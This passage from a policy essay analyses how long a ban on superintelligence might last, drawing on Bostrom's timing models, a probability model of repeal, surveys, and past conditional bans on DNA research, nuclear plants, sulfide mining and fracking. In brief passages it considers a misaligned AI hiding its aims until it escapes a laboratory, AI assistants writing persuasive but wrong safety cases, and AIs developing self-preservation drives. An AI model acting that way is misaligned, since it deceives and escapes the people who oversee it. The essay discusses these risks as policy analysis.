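Officials might adopt it anyway. Ball imagined a law under which the nine justices of the Supreme Court voted on whether each new model was likely to take over the world. He wouldn't support such a law, but he expected all nine to vote no and wasn't worried about the outcome. He was worried about a panel that included union representatives and other interested parties, who would also ask whether a model might eliminate jobs and could block a useful one. Bostrom thinks a rule allowing development once a system met safety standards might be better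 in theory than an outright ban, but that sensible criteria would be hard to define precisely. If the criteria were vague, officials would have to decide how strict to be, and the public is more likely to blame an official for approving a disaster than for delaying a benefit.

### Repeal, amendment and breach

A legislature that can pass a ban can also repeal it, whether or not the ban includes a condition for lifting it. In *Aldridge v. Williams* (1845), a dispute about import duties, the US Supreme Court wrote that it was impossible to suppose Congress "could have doubted its power to repeal, or modify afterwards" the duties it had imposed.

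Some supporters of a ban make the same point. The LessWrong post *Reasons to sign a statement to ban superintelligence* defends a different statement, which was then circulating privately. It tells people who would not support a permanent ban that "There is no such thing as a permanent ban". It favors a ban at least as hard to overturn as those on human cloning and on CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, but "not impossibly hard".

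In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Bernie Sanders's US Senate office announced a bill that would ban superintelligence "permanently" and pause other advanced AI development until a federal regulator had established safety rules. If the bill became law, a later Congress could repeal the ban by the same procedure as the pause, so "permanent" means that the ban stays in force unless lawmakers act.

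Even a condition that legislators know how to meet may not end a ban automatically. Sanders's earlier bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), quotes the Statement in its findings. It would stop the construction of AI data centers until Congress passed laws to review AI products before release, share the economic gains with workers and protect local communities. One of those laws would also have to include a provision that "expressly terminates the moratorium". Without that provision, the moratorium would continue even if Congress met all the other requirements.

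Legislators could write a superintelligence ban to lapse automatically once scientists and the public agree, or to require a new vote even then. A ban that lapses automatically would differ from a permanent one only once its conditions were met. The critics are therefore right that an unmeetable condition makes a ban as lasting as a permanent one, but legislators could still repeal either.

It is hard to predict whether a ban would be left in place. Ball remarked that the American system makes it "quite hard to pass new laws". This makes a ban hard to enact, but it would also make an existing one hard to repeal. Bostrom thinks the danger of permanence is greatest under a tightly enforced international prohibition, because development could not continue anywhere. By contrast, a leading company's unilateral pause ends as soon as a competitor catches up. He also thinks a government moratorium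 is more likely to last too long if it comes from a political campaign that stigmatizes the idea of superintelligence than if it comes from technical judgment.

On the other hand, Americans elect a new Congress every two years, so a ban would have to survive fifty of them to last a century. Any of them might repeal it for reasons that had little to do with whether superintelligence could be controlled, such as suspicion that a rival country was cheating. Voters might also lose patience. Bostrom calculates that old and sick people generally have the most to gain from an early launch, and every electorate includes many of them.

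A ban can also fail without a vote. Developers might move to countries that refuse to join, or governments might run secret programs. Bostrom mentions a more extreme case in which hardware and algorithms keep improving during a pause until consumer machines can run a superintelligence and nobody can enforce the ban. The ban would still be law, so an unmeetable condition would still make it legally permanent, but superintelligence might exist anyway.

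### Ball's circularity objection

The ban could also last forever if control is possible. In Shapira's debate, Ball objected that researchers cannot tell whether superintelligence is safe without building "at least big parts of it". If the ban forbids building those parts, scientists may never get the evidence they need to agree that a control method works, even if one exists.

Bostrom's model of safety research gives Ball some support. Before advanced AI is ready to deploy, researchers can study only its precursors, and Bostrom expects moderate progress. Once they have the system itself, he expects a "safety windfall" of very rapid progress for weeks or months, then fast progress for about a year, as they probe the system and use its abilities to help them. Progress then returns to roughly its earlier rate for several years before becoming very slow. An effective ban would keep researchers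 in the stage before the windfall. But they would still make moderate progress there, so on Bostrom's assumptions a ban would delay the evidence without ruling it out.

How much a ban would delay the evidence depends on where legislators draw the line. The Statement's high threshold would let researchers build and test much that falls below it, perhaps including some of Ball's "big parts". Other proposals would restrict more research. Sanders and Casar's bill, as summarized in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers any system that matches human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks" or could easily be modified to do so. A draft treaty reproduced in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* would also forbid activities that "materially advance toward" superintelligence, because nobody knows exactly when further progress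 would produce it. This protects people against developers reaching superintelligence by accident, but it also forbids much of the research that could answer Ball.

Another reply is that engineers can sometimes establish safety before they build, as a commentator named Simeon told Ball in the exchange that Mowshowitz collected. Tegmark's reactor example fits this reply better than his drug example does, because the company must make its calculation before it gets permission to start construction. But reactor designers work from the measured properties of uranium and steel and the records of earlier reactors. Developers of superintelligence would need a theory that carried over from weaker systems, and people who accept the uncontrollability arguments doubt that there will be one.

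Tegmark also compared AI research with biology, where scientists may study dangerous pathogens only in special laboratories and with prior approval. A superintelligence ban could exempt approved laboratories in the same way. This would remove the circularity but create the monopoly that Ball fears. It would also be reckless if a misaligned system hides its aims until it has escaped control, because the disaster would then most likely start in an approved laboratory.

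Tegmark said in the debate that he would be very happy to begin with a requirement that companies make a good quantitative case "before we launch it". A company could meet that requirement by building a superintelligence and testing it privately, so Ball's objection would no longer apply. But the Statement prohibits development, and Tegmark also said that nobody should be allowed to build superintelligence before it can be controlled. Ball had some reason to say in his closing remarks that Tegmark had spent little time defending the Statement itself.

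Ball's objection therefore holds against a ban that covers all the research leading up to superintelligence. It is much weaker against a ban that applies only above a high capability threshold, unless researchers turn out to learn nothing useful about stronger systems by studying weaker ones.

### Postponement and public refusal

Even if scientists agreed that a safety method worked, officials might keep postponing the launch. In a footnote, Bostrom compares them to a swimmer who has resolved to get into cold water but balks at the edge. Each time the launch date arrives, the danger is immediate and the benefit is further off, so they decide to wait a little longer. The delays could continue without any individual being inconsistent, because if the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, each new group can sensibly prefer to wait a few decades. Bostrom thinks competition would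 normally prevent this, and worries more about an international body with broad discretion over timing, which a global ban might create.

The ban also requires public buy-in, so solving the control problem completely would not end it if the public still objected. Tegmark told Ball that the first signatories had joined for many reasons. Mike Mullen worried that loss of control would threaten national security. Others, from Steve Bannon to Bernie Sanders, feared that superintelligence would make workers obsolete and leave them dependent on handouts. Religious leaders thought it harmful to human dignity. Proof of control might satisfy Mullen, but even a perfectly controlled superintelligence could still make workers obsolete.

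Polls suggest that many people are less firmly opposed. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites a Future of Life Institute poll, supported by a Reuters/Ipsos poll, in which 64% of Americans said that superintelligence should not be developed until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. If they mean what they say, these respondents would drop this objection once someone demonstrated safety and controllability. But dropping it would not amount to strong support, and some of them may have other objections.

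A reader of Mowshowitz's newsletter complained that no technology "from fire to the printing press" to cellphones had ever met the Statement's criteria, because each provoked a moral panic. This overstates the criteria, since a technology can have strong public buy-in even if some people panic. But people came to accept cars and cellphones largely by using them, while the Statement requires public approval of superintelligence before anyone has one, so the public could face a version of the problem that Ball raised for scientists.

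### If scientists agreed that control is impossible

The Statement has no clause for a scientific consensus that nobody could ever control a superintelligence. If such a consensus formed, the ban would continue, but its first condition could not be met unless scientists changed their minds. Legislators would then have to choose whether to keep the wording, replace it with an openly permanent ban, or repeal the ban because there was nothing left to wait for.

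The right choice would depend on what the scientists had agreed on. If they thought superintelligence would certainly escape control and kill everyone, there would be no case for repeal. *Reasons to sign a statement to ban superintelligence* argues similarly that people who doubt anyone will ever be confident enough to lift a ban have a reason to support one, since the problem may be too hard for humanity to solve. But scientists might agree only that nobody could reduce the risk further. If the risk of everyone dying were fixed at 50%, Bostrom's figures for people now alive would favor launching at once, because 50% is well below his 97% threshold. Few governments would reason this way, but the example shows that despair about safety research could lead to repeal as well as to a permanent ban.

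A consensus that people would certainly lose control would probably make a ban easier to keep, because governments that expected to lose control would have less reason to cheat. Tegmark calls the competition to release an uncontrollable superintelligence a "suicide race", and argues that the Chinese Communist Party would not let a company build something that could overthrow it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* uses game theory to challenge the assumption that a pause is against a country's own interest.

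Scientists could also wrongly agree that control is impossible. Funders would then probably stop paying for the research that might have corrected the mistake, and the ban could last indefinitely as a result.

### The four possible outcomes

Each cell in the table lists the main ways to reach that outcome. The ban also counts as ended if somebody builds a superintelligence despite it.

| | The ban ends | The ban never ends |
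|---|---|---|
| **Control is possible** | Researchers develop a method on weaker systems or in a licensed laboratory, scientists and the public accept it, and legislators lift the ban. Or legislators repeal the ban, or somebody breaks it, before a method is ready. | The ban forbids the research that would show control to be possible; scientists wrongly conclude that it is impossible; the public refuses; or officials keep postponing the decision. |
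| **Control is impossible** | Scientists reach a mistaken consensus and the public goes along with it; legislators repeal the ban with its condition unmet; or somebody builds a superintelligence illegally. | Scientists remain divided or agree that control is impossible, every later legislature keeps the ban, and governments manage to enforce it. |

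## Estimating how long the ban would last

Someone who is unsure whether superintelligence can be controlled can't say whether the ban would be permanent, but she can estimate how likely it is to still be in force after 20 or 50 years. To do this, she needs to estimate the probability that control is impossible, how quickly researchers would achieve it if it is possible, and how often bans like this end for other reasons.

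### A model with three inputs

The model turns those judgments into three numbers.

- *q* is her credence that control is impossible, meaning how probable she takes this to be on a scale from 0 to 1.
- *h* is the yearly chance, if control is possible, that researchers achieve it and the people who must agree do so.
- *r* is the yearly chance that the ban ends anyway, through repeal or a mistaken consensus.

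The chance that the ban still stands after *t* years is then

e^(−*rt*) × [*q* + (1 − *q*)e^(−*ht*)]

The bracket is the chance that genuine success has not yet ended the ban. Its first term, *q*, is the probability that success is impossible, which doesn't change with time. If success is possible, which has probability 1 − *q*, the chance that it hasn't come yet is e^(−*ht*), where e is about 2.718. For example, if *h* is 0.05, roughly 95% of such bans survive each year, so about 36% would survive twenty years. The formula gives 37% because it lets success arrive at any moment rather than once a year. The factor in front of the bracket is the chance that the ban has also escaped repeal and mistaken consensus.

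These values are illustrative, since nobody has measured any of the three. Suppose *h* is 0.05 and *r* is 0, so that only genuine success can end the ban. For someone with *q* = 0.3, the chance that the ban still stands after 20 years is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.37, or 0.56.

| *q* | *r* | Still standing after 20 years | Still standing after 50 years | Even odds that it has ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.36 | after 25 years |
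| 0.95 | 0 | 0.97 | 0.95 | never |
| 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.46 | 0.22 | after 17 years |
| 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.79 | 0.58 | after 64 years |

If only success can end the ban, the chance that it still stands falls toward *q* but not below it. A person with *q* = 0.3 should then give the ban a 30% chance of being permanent. But if the ban can also be repealed, at a rate *r* of only 1% a year, even someone who is 95% sure that control is impossible should give it only a 13% chance of lasting 200 years. Her estimate depends mainly on *r*, which is a question about politics, and the history of other bans is better evidence for it than anything in computer science.

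The model leaves out cases where control is possible but the ban never ends, for example because the public never agrees to lift it or because the ban forbids the research needed to end it. The simplest correction is to add the probability of those cases to *q*, so that *q* becomes the credence that the conditions will never be met. This always increases the estimated length of the ban.

### What twenty years of failure would show

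If researchers try to control superintelligence for twenty years and fail, everyone should become more confident that it can't be done. In the model, with *q* = 0.3 and *h* = 0.05, the chance of seeing no success for twenty years is 0.56, and 0.30 of that comes from the case where control is impossible. The credence that control is impossible therefore rises from 0.30 to 0.30/0.56, or 0.54. After fifty years without success, it is 0.84.

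The ban therefore becomes more likely to survive another twenty years as it ages. A new ban has a 0.56 chance of lasting twenty years, but one that has already lasted twenty has a 0.71 chance of lasting twenty more. A supporter could honestly expect the ban to be temporary when it passes and, a generation later, expect it to be permanent.

The value of *r* doesn't affect this update as long as it is the same whether or not control is possible. But mistaken consensus can only happen if control is impossible, so it makes *r* differ between the two cases. If *r* is 0.01 and comes entirely from mistaken consensus, the credence that control is impossible is 0.49 after twenty years instead of 0.54, because the absence of a mistaken consensus is slight evidence that control is possible.

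The update also depends on researchers having had a real chance to succeed. If the ban stopped all relevant research, *h* would be 0, and twenty years without success would not justify any update. Critics who think the ban would stop the research therefore can't also treat a lack of progress under it as evidence that control is impossible.

### Survey evidence on whether control is possible

Surveys give little help with estimating *q*, because most of their questions are about related issues. The closest is *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), for which Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published machine-learning papers, and received 111 responses. Of the respondents, 35% agreed with the statement "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), the average was 2.93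 among academics, 2.71 in industry and 1.29 among the roughly ten safety researchers. Slightly more than half of respondents agreed that "Self-preservation and control drives will spontaneously emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs".

The other 65% do not necessarily think control is impossible. Some of them chose the neutral option, and a person can doubt that an off switch will *always* work while expecting engineers to build one that works for a particular system. The statement also covers AI in general, whereas the consensus condition concerns superintelligence.

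In Field's survey, respondents who wanted artificial general intelligence soon (he defined it as AI better at science and engineering than the best human scientists) averaged 3.4 on the off-switch question, and those who never wanted it averaged 1.8. Beliefs about control may drive views on policy, or the reverse. The survey also found that 58% of respondents had at most heard the name of scalable oversight, the approach whose failure rate Tegmark and his students calculated, so many of them were in a poor position to estimate how likely such research is to succeed.

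Larger surveys address the question less directly. In a University College London survey of 4,260 AI researchers, 54% thought AI had more benefits than risks and 9% thought the opposite (Tech Brew, 2025). They answered in the summer of 2024, before reasoning models arrived. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favored slowing or stopping frontier AI development. People can favor that because they think control is impossible, or because they think it is possible but will take time.

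People who work on security seem more pessimistic. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, respondents were very confident that AI will operate outside human control within ten years. But somebody could make this forecast and still believe that a more careful world would keep control.

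Individual experts disagree widely, and some have changed their minds quickly. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that David Dalrymple, a program director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming alignment research makes no further progress. The article itself argues that some of the biggest problems are far from solved. Field cites a much higher estimate from Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 99%. These are estimates of harm, not of *q*, but they suggest that neither 0.3 nor 0.95 is an unreasonable value to try. Nobody can justify a precise figure from this evidence, so any estimate of the ban's length would have to be a wide range.

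### Whether a ban would slow the research that could end it

A ban could reduce *h* by denying researchers the "safety windfall" that Bostrom expects once they have a finished system. In most of his scenarios, before the system exists, researchers reduce the risk of catastrophe by 5% or 10% of its current level each year. Once they have the system, they reduce it at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, then 25% a year for another year.

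Those sixteen months of work would cut the risk by almost half. Researchers without the system would need about six years to do the same at 10% a year, and about thirteen at 5%. On Bostrom's assumptions, a ban would therefore delay safety research by roughly a decade, which is serious but far from permanent. Twenty years of research at 10% a year would bring a risk of 50% down to about 6%. His rates are guesses, however, and letting the risk keep falling toward zero assumes that control is possible.

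A ban could also change how many people work on safety. Bostrom suggests that calls for a pause might increase funding for safety research, because governments and companies would see funding it as a more acceptable alternative to pausing. He also warns that badly designed rules might produce paperwork that crowds out serious research. Companies that pay for safety research because they hope to sell a superintelligence would lose much of their reason to continue, so a ban meant to end would probably need public funding for that research.

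If the ban halved *h* from 0.05 to 0.025, the chance that it still stood after 50 years would rise from 0.36 to 0.50 for someone with *q* = 0.3. It would rise by only about one percentage point for someone with *q* = 0.95, who already thinks the research is almost certainly hopeless.

AI could raise *h* by doing much of the research itself. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies wrote that those companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. A ban with the Statement's high threshold might allow very capable research assistants short of superintelligence. If they doubled *h* to 0.1, the chance that the ban stood after 20 years would fall from 0.56 to 0.39 for someone with *q* = 0.3. If the research still hadn't succeeded by then, her credence in impossibility would rise to 0.76, because 20 years of failure are stronger evidence of impossibility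 when the research is faster.

One might expect less than this because *h* includes the time scientists take to agree, and people would have to check whatever the machines produced. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls keeping fully automated AI research safe a "wicked problem", in which nobody can completely test a remedy before using it, and argues that meaningful human inspection would slow the process greatly. A proof that a computer can check would be easier to accept than a long argument about why a risk is low, but even a valid proof helps only if people have stated the right safety requirement.

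The same assistants would also make the ban harder to keep. They could help a secret project build a superintelligence, or write a persuasive but wrong safety case that leads scientists to a mistaken consensus. Either would shorten the ban by ending it badly. A lower threshold, like that in Sanders and Casar's bill, would reduce this danger but forbid many of the assistants.

### How long Bostrom thinks people should wait

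The duration model estimates how long a ban would last, whereas Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is the most detailed attempt to work out how long a delay *should* last. Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that is otherwise fatal. A patient may sensibly wait for a better surgeon, but the disease could kill her while she waits.

His basic timing model turns the life expectancies of 40 and 1,400 years into constant yearly death risks of 1 in 40 before a successful launch and 1 in 1,400 after it. If safety research also reduces the risk of a fatal launch by a fixed percentage each year, the best moment to launch is when that risk has fallen to

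(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *k*)

where *m*₀ is the yearly death risk before the launch, *m*₁ is the risk afterward, and *k* is the rate of safety progress. With progress of 10% a year, *k* is about 0.105 and the formula gives 19%. At a risk of 50%, another year of research removes about five percentage points, which is worth more than the deaths that occur in the meantime. At 19% it removes only about two points, which roughly balances them. Starting from 50%, it takes 9.4 years to reach that level.

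Some of Bostrom's results are below. In the columns marked "3% discount", people value each future year of life 3% less than the year before it.

| Yearly safety progress | 50% starting risk, no discount | 50% starting risk, 3% discount | 99% starting risk, no discount | 99% starting risk, 3% discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Never launch | Never launch | Never launch |
| 0.1% | Launch now | Wait 142 years | Wait 58 years | Wait 825 years |
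| 1% | Launch now | Wait 29 years | Wait 36 years | Wait 97 years |
| 10% | Wait 9 years | Wait 11 years | Wait 16 years | Wait 18 years |

For someone who accepts the uncontrollability arguments, the best delay is centuries or forever (top right of the table). For someone who expects moderate safety progress, it is less than twenty years at either starting risk (bottom row).

The results also depend heavily on how people value a very long life. If the risk stays at 50%, discounting changes the best choice from launching immediately to never launching. With the same discount, launching immediately would again be best if life after the launch were twice as good as life today. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life instead of more than a thousand, the highest risk worth accepting in an immediate launch would fall from 97% to 33%.

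In the models where progress speeds up once the system exists, Bostrom would put most of the delay at the end. His slogan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers would build the system quickly, then pause for months or a few years before deploying it. In one scenario, the system is 20 years away and the starting risk is 50%, and the best policy is to launch almost 19 years sooner than that. The Statement would do nearly the reverse, stopping developers before they built the system.

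### Objections to the timing argument

The most common objection is that Bostrom counts only people who are alive now. A commenter on the version he posted to LessWrong argued that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality, which would probably have led to extinction long ago. Bostrom answered that he doesn't endorse this standpoint as the whole of ethics, but thinks it should have some influence, like one party in a parliament. He added that voters and governments already give little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now.

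The case for waiting is much stronger if future generations count fully. Bostrom notes that his 2003 paper on delayed technological development showed that even very long delays can then be best if they make extinction less likely. In Binder's *a simple model of agi deployment risk*, a 2021 forerunner he cites, the best time to launch is when the yearly rate of safety improvement has fallen to the yearly background danger. Ordinary deaths do not threaten humanity's survival, so if future generations count fully, the background danger is far smaller than 1 in 40 and the wait is longer.

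Another commenter objected that the calculation leaves out things people want, such as happy children and a world that doesn't end. Bostrom agreed that concern for children favors waiting, but said concern for aging parents favors haste. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom does say the analysis doesn't by itself support any policy, but readers could easily miss this because his slogan begins with "swift".

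The model's death rate is also too high in the near term. A constant risk of 1 in 40 means that 2.5% of people die each year, but Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or less than 0.8% of the world's population. Although the average person has about 40 years left, most deaths come late in that period, so fewer people would die during a short delay than the model implies. With a death rate of 0.8%, the formula would make it best to launch when the risk falls to about 6% instead of 19%, and the wait from a starting risk of 50% would be about 20 years instead of 9. But 0.8% is too low for a wait that long, because the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age. On Bostrom's other assumptions, the answer is probably somewhere in between.

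Better medicine would lengthen the ban further. If people became confident that ordinary research would soon slow aging by 90%, Bostrom thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years to launch superintelligence, when the risk would be minimal. The Statement doesn't restrict medical AI below its threshold, so this medical progress would still be possible during a long ban.

Some people who want a delay would set an end date. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed in July 2026 to postpone superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). This delay would not be permanent, but it would end whether or not researchers had a control method everyone accepted. With *q* = 0.3 and *h* = 0.05, there is a 65% chance that they would still not have one after 14 years. Bostrom's work on safety tests favors a condition over a date, because he finds that launching when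 the tests look good and waiting when they don't does better than any fixed pause. However, his tests begin only after somebody has built the system, whereas the Statement requires the evidence before the system is built.

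## How conditional bans in other fields have ended

Past bans in other fields give some idea of whether lawmakers keep a ban until its condition is met. Since 1974, scientists or governments have halted certain genetic experiments, nuclear plants, sulfide mines, fracking, whaling and the birth of gene-edited children, pending better evidence, wider agreement or a review. Only one of these six bans ended because its condition was met, after about seven months.

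### The pause on recombinant DNA experiments

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. In the early 1970s they learned to put it into bacteria, and some of them worried that the altered bacteria might escape and spread. The biochemist Paul Berg gathered a small group at MIT in April 1974, and on 26 July the group published a letter in *Science* asking scientists to hold off on the experiments it thought most dangerous. These involved animal tumor viruses or made bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. Time's *Doomsday* describes the request as a "temporary ban."

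Berg's group asked scientists to wait until they had evaluated the hazards better or had found adequate ways to stop recombinant DNA molecules from spreading. This condition was fairly easy to meet, since good containment would satisfy it even if the hazards remained uncertain. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, many scientists protested, but everyone observed the pause. The group had also called for an international conference to assess the hazards, so there was little basis for calling the pause a disguised permanent ban.

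The conference met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, with about 150 scientists and some lawyers. They agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to its estimated risk. For some experiments, these included using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. A few experiments stayed off limits. In June 1976, the National Institutes of Health issued detailed rules for the research it funded.

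The participants at Asilomar judged that the risk of the experiments was acceptable with the right containment, which is close to the risk-based reading of the Statement's consensus condition. Nobody had shown that the experiments were harmless, and most of the evidence for that came later, from doing them. The participants were also judging their own field. Berg had given up a tumor virus experiment of his own two years before the letter, and he and his colleagues wanted to get back to work. That made them likely to lift the moratorium, but it could also have led them to a mistaken consensus, though decades of experience suggest that they were right.

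### California's wait for nuclear waste disposal

Governor Jerry Brown signed California's nuclear laws on 3 June 1976. Five days later, voters rejected Proposition 15, a stricter measure, by about two to one. Supporters of the laws had presented them as the milder choice. The laws exempted four reactors at two existing sites, Diablo Canyon and San Onofre. For any other plant, the state's Energy Commission must find that the federal government has approved a "demonstrated technology or means for the disposal of high-level nuclear waste" (LegalFix, *Section 25524.2*). A separate provision covers reprocessing used fuel.

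The commission would have to report its finding to the state legislature, which would then have 100 legislative days to reject it (U.S. Supreme Court, *Pacific Gas & Electric Co. v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission*, 1983). So a federal agency, a state commission and the legislature can each keep the ban in place.

Two utilities challenged the ban, arguing that federal law left states no power over nuclear safety. The Court agreed about safety but upheld the ban because it accepted California's statement that its purpose was economic. The economic concern was that, without permanent disposal, used fuel would fill the storage pools and reactors might have to shut down. The law's sponsors therefore had a strong legal reason to talk about cost rather than radiation, whichever worried them more.

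The California Energy Commission reported in January 1978 that it could not yet make the required findings, and three utilities asked it to reconsider. In its reply, which Ryan (1978) passed on to federal regulators in *California Energy Commission Order Denying Petition*, the commission called its decision advisory rather than final. It said it expected important developments in the near future and listed federal work on waste that it would watch, including a pilot plant for isolating waste.

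Nearly half a century later, the condition is still unmet. *Why California Is Reconsidering Its Decision to Shun Nuclear Power* (Penn, 2026) reported in September that the federal government had yet to find a permanent home for used fuel. Permanent storage is possible, since Finland has built a deep repository for its own fuel. In the United States, Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada in 2002, but Nevada fought the plan and the Obama administration abandoned it. California's ban depended on a decision by others who had little reason to care about the state's reactors.

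Critics mostly call the law a ban outright rather than arguing that it is a disguised one. The Independent Institute's *Ensuring Power Reliability in California* (2026) quotes the conditions and still calls the law the "nuclear ban". The Washington Examiner's *Nearly 50-year-old law hamstrings nuclear energy in California* reports that state lawmakers tried to repeal it as early as 2008. They tried again in 2026 but settled for a study of new reactors, according to ExchangeMonitor's *California lawmakers backtrack on removing state nuclear ban* (May 2026).

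Gavin Newsom had signed the study bill by the end of September. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs legislation to accelerate California’s fusion industry* (2026) quotes the bill's sponsor, Lisa Calderon, as saying that California based its choice fifty years ago on "the technologies and needs of that era" and now faced a different reality. Penn found that lawmakers had become much less worried about storing used fuel and more worried about meeting their clean energy goals, so if they repeal the ban, it will be because they want the electricity, not because the law's condition has been met.

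New Jersey legislators ended a conditional ban on new nuclear plants by replacing the condition with one that operators already knew how to meet. Under a 1973 coastal law, a new plant needed a method of waste disposal that met a federal standard. Bloomberg Government's *NJ Opens Door to Nuclear, as NY Lawmakers Weigh Hitting Pause* notes that the law didn't explicitly ban new plants, but the governor's office called its requirement "an outdated standard that cannot be met". Governor Mikie Sherrill signed a replacement in April 2026, ending what Nuclear News' *New Jersey moves on from de facto nuclear moratorium* (2026) called a de facto moratorium. The new law lets the state approve a plant that has safe waste *storage*, and existing plants already store their waste.

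State restrictions on new nuclear plants provide a rough check on *r*, the yearly chance in the duration model that a ban ends without genuine success. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), which favors nuclear power, counts fourteen states that adopted restrictions, beginning in the mid-1970s. Some banned new plants outright, some required a vote of the legislature or the public, and some blocked plants until there was a federal waste site. Almost half of these states have dropped their restrictions. If that means six of fourteen over about 45 years, the constant rate that fits is ln(14/8)/45, or 1.2% a year, close to the 1% used to illustrate the model.

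But the rate was not constant. At 1.2% a year, five or six states should have repealed their laws in the first forty years, and none did. Wisconsin was the first, in 2016, and over the following decade the rate was between 5% and 6% a year. The Alliance attributes the change to rising demand for electricity and to climate goals. The early repeals probably also made it easier for other states to follow. Anyone estimating how long a superintelligence ban would last should therefore expect long periods without repeals, followed by many close together.

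### Wisconsin's "prove it first" mining law

Wisconsin set a condition precise enough for a company to try to meet. Sulfide ores contain metals such as copper and zinc mixed with sulfur minerals, which can leach acid into streams and groundwater once miners expose them to air and water. In the 1990s Exxon was backing a large sulfide mine near Crandon, in the north of the state. The Wisconsin Legislature's *1997 Wisconsin Act 171* (1998), which became law on 22 April 1998, stopped the state from issuing permits for such mines until its Department of Natural Resources had verified two things:

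- A mine in acid-forming sulfide ore and rock, somewhere in the United States or Canada, had operated for at least ten years without polluting water.
- A mine in such ore and rock had been closed for at least ten years without polluting water.

(Some accounts date the law to 1997, the year in its name.) The department would recommend a decision, and an administrative law judge would make it.

In January 1999, the company behind the Crandon project, by then called Nicolet Minerals, submitted three example mines, in California, Arizona and the Canadian Arctic. Supporters of the law now saw how easy it might be to satisfy, and petitioned for rules requiring a single mine to pass both tests, in surroundings similar to those of the proposed mine. The state's Natural Resources Board unanimously refused that December. The Wisconsin Department of Natural Resources' *1997 Act 171* reports that legislators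 had rejected a similarity requirement several times, and that many of the petition's supporters admitted the law as passed did not achieve what they had intended.

In May 2002 the department decided that the Arizona mine did not qualify. The department had no evidence of pollution there, but it had too little information about the years after closure. That left one mine for each test. George Meyer, who had headed the department when the law passed, later told Isthmus, a weekly paper in Madison, that staff had been about to accept the company's examples when the company gave up the project in 2003.

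Meyer, who had opposed the law, thought the examples were useless. One mine was in frozen tundra and another was in a desert with no surface water, so neither was good evidence about mining in the wet forests of northern Wisconsin. If his account is right, the company nearly met the condition within five years, using evidence that had little to do with whether its own mine would be safe. Finke worries that companies will treat AI treaties the same way, satisfying the letter of a condition and ignoring its purpose.

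Regulators never made a final finding that any applicant had met the condition, so critics called the law a "de facto ban", according to WPR's *Gov. Walker Signs Bill Lifting Mining Moratorium* (2017). Defenders rejected the label. In WPR's *Concerns Over Sulfide Mining Resurface With Tiffany's Bill To Ease Permitting*, the sociologist Al Gedicks, a longtime opponent of mining in the state, said the industry had claimed for twenty years that it could mine safely, and he summed up the law's response as "OK, fine, show us." Spencer Black, who wrote the law, argued in 1997 that minerals that had been in the ground for hundreds of millions of years could stay there a few years more.

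State senator Jon Erpenbach (2017), in *Issues statement on repeal of “prove it safe” law for mining*, defended the law by saying that it did not prohibit mining and only required companies to prove they could do it without harm. He then added that they "just cannot do that". If he meant that they never could, he was describing a de facto permanent ban while denying that it was a ban.

In 1998 only eleven legislators voted against the law. By 2017 Republicans controlled both houses, and they repealed it by 19 votes to 14 in the Senate and 53 to 38 in the Assembly, according to Urban Milwaukee's *Governor Walker Signs “Mining for America” Bill into Law in Rhinelander*. Governor Scott Walker, who had voted for the moratorium as a member of the Assembly, signed the repeal on 11 December 2017 and said technology had improved. The repeal took effect on 1 July 2018, according to the Wisconsin Legislative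 Council's *Nonferrous Metallic Mining*.

Supporters of repeal said that a Wisconsin mine had in effect already met the condition. In WPR's *Mining Bill Draws Support, Opposition*, the hydrologist Steve Donohue pointed to the Flambeau mine near Ladysmith, which had closed in 1997, and said that what the state wanted in 1998 "has been met right here in Wisconsin". But Flambeau had produced ore for only about four years, so it could not have passed the ten-year operating test. The state also listed a stream on the property as impaired by copper and zinc, though it gave the source as unknown. Legislators decided that mining was safe enough without requiring anyone to apply the existing test.

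Companies are exploring for metals in Wisconsin again, and *What Wisconsin's 2026 governor candidates say about mining* (Schultz, 2026) gives the repeal as one reason. Democrats introduced *Assembly Bill 632* (Wisconsin Legislature, 2025) to restore the moratorium. The bill would also have required the example mines to be in a "similar" ore body, a requirement legislators had refused in the 1990s. It failed in March 2026.

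### England's fracking moratorium

Fracking means pumping fluid into rock at high pressure to crack it and release gas. In August 2019 a tremor of magnitude 2.9 halted work at Preston New Road, a site in Lancashire. On 2 November the UK government announced a moratorium "until compelling new evidence is provided" that fracking could be safe. *Government ends support for fracking* cites a report by the regulator, the Oil and Gas Authority, which found that nobody could yet accurately predict how likely or how strong such tremors would be.

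The moratorium was a policy, not a law. The responsible minister would presume against any new application but still consider each one, and would decide what counted as compelling. Andrea Leadsom, the minister at the time, spoke of the "huge potential" of British shale gas when she announced the moratorium.

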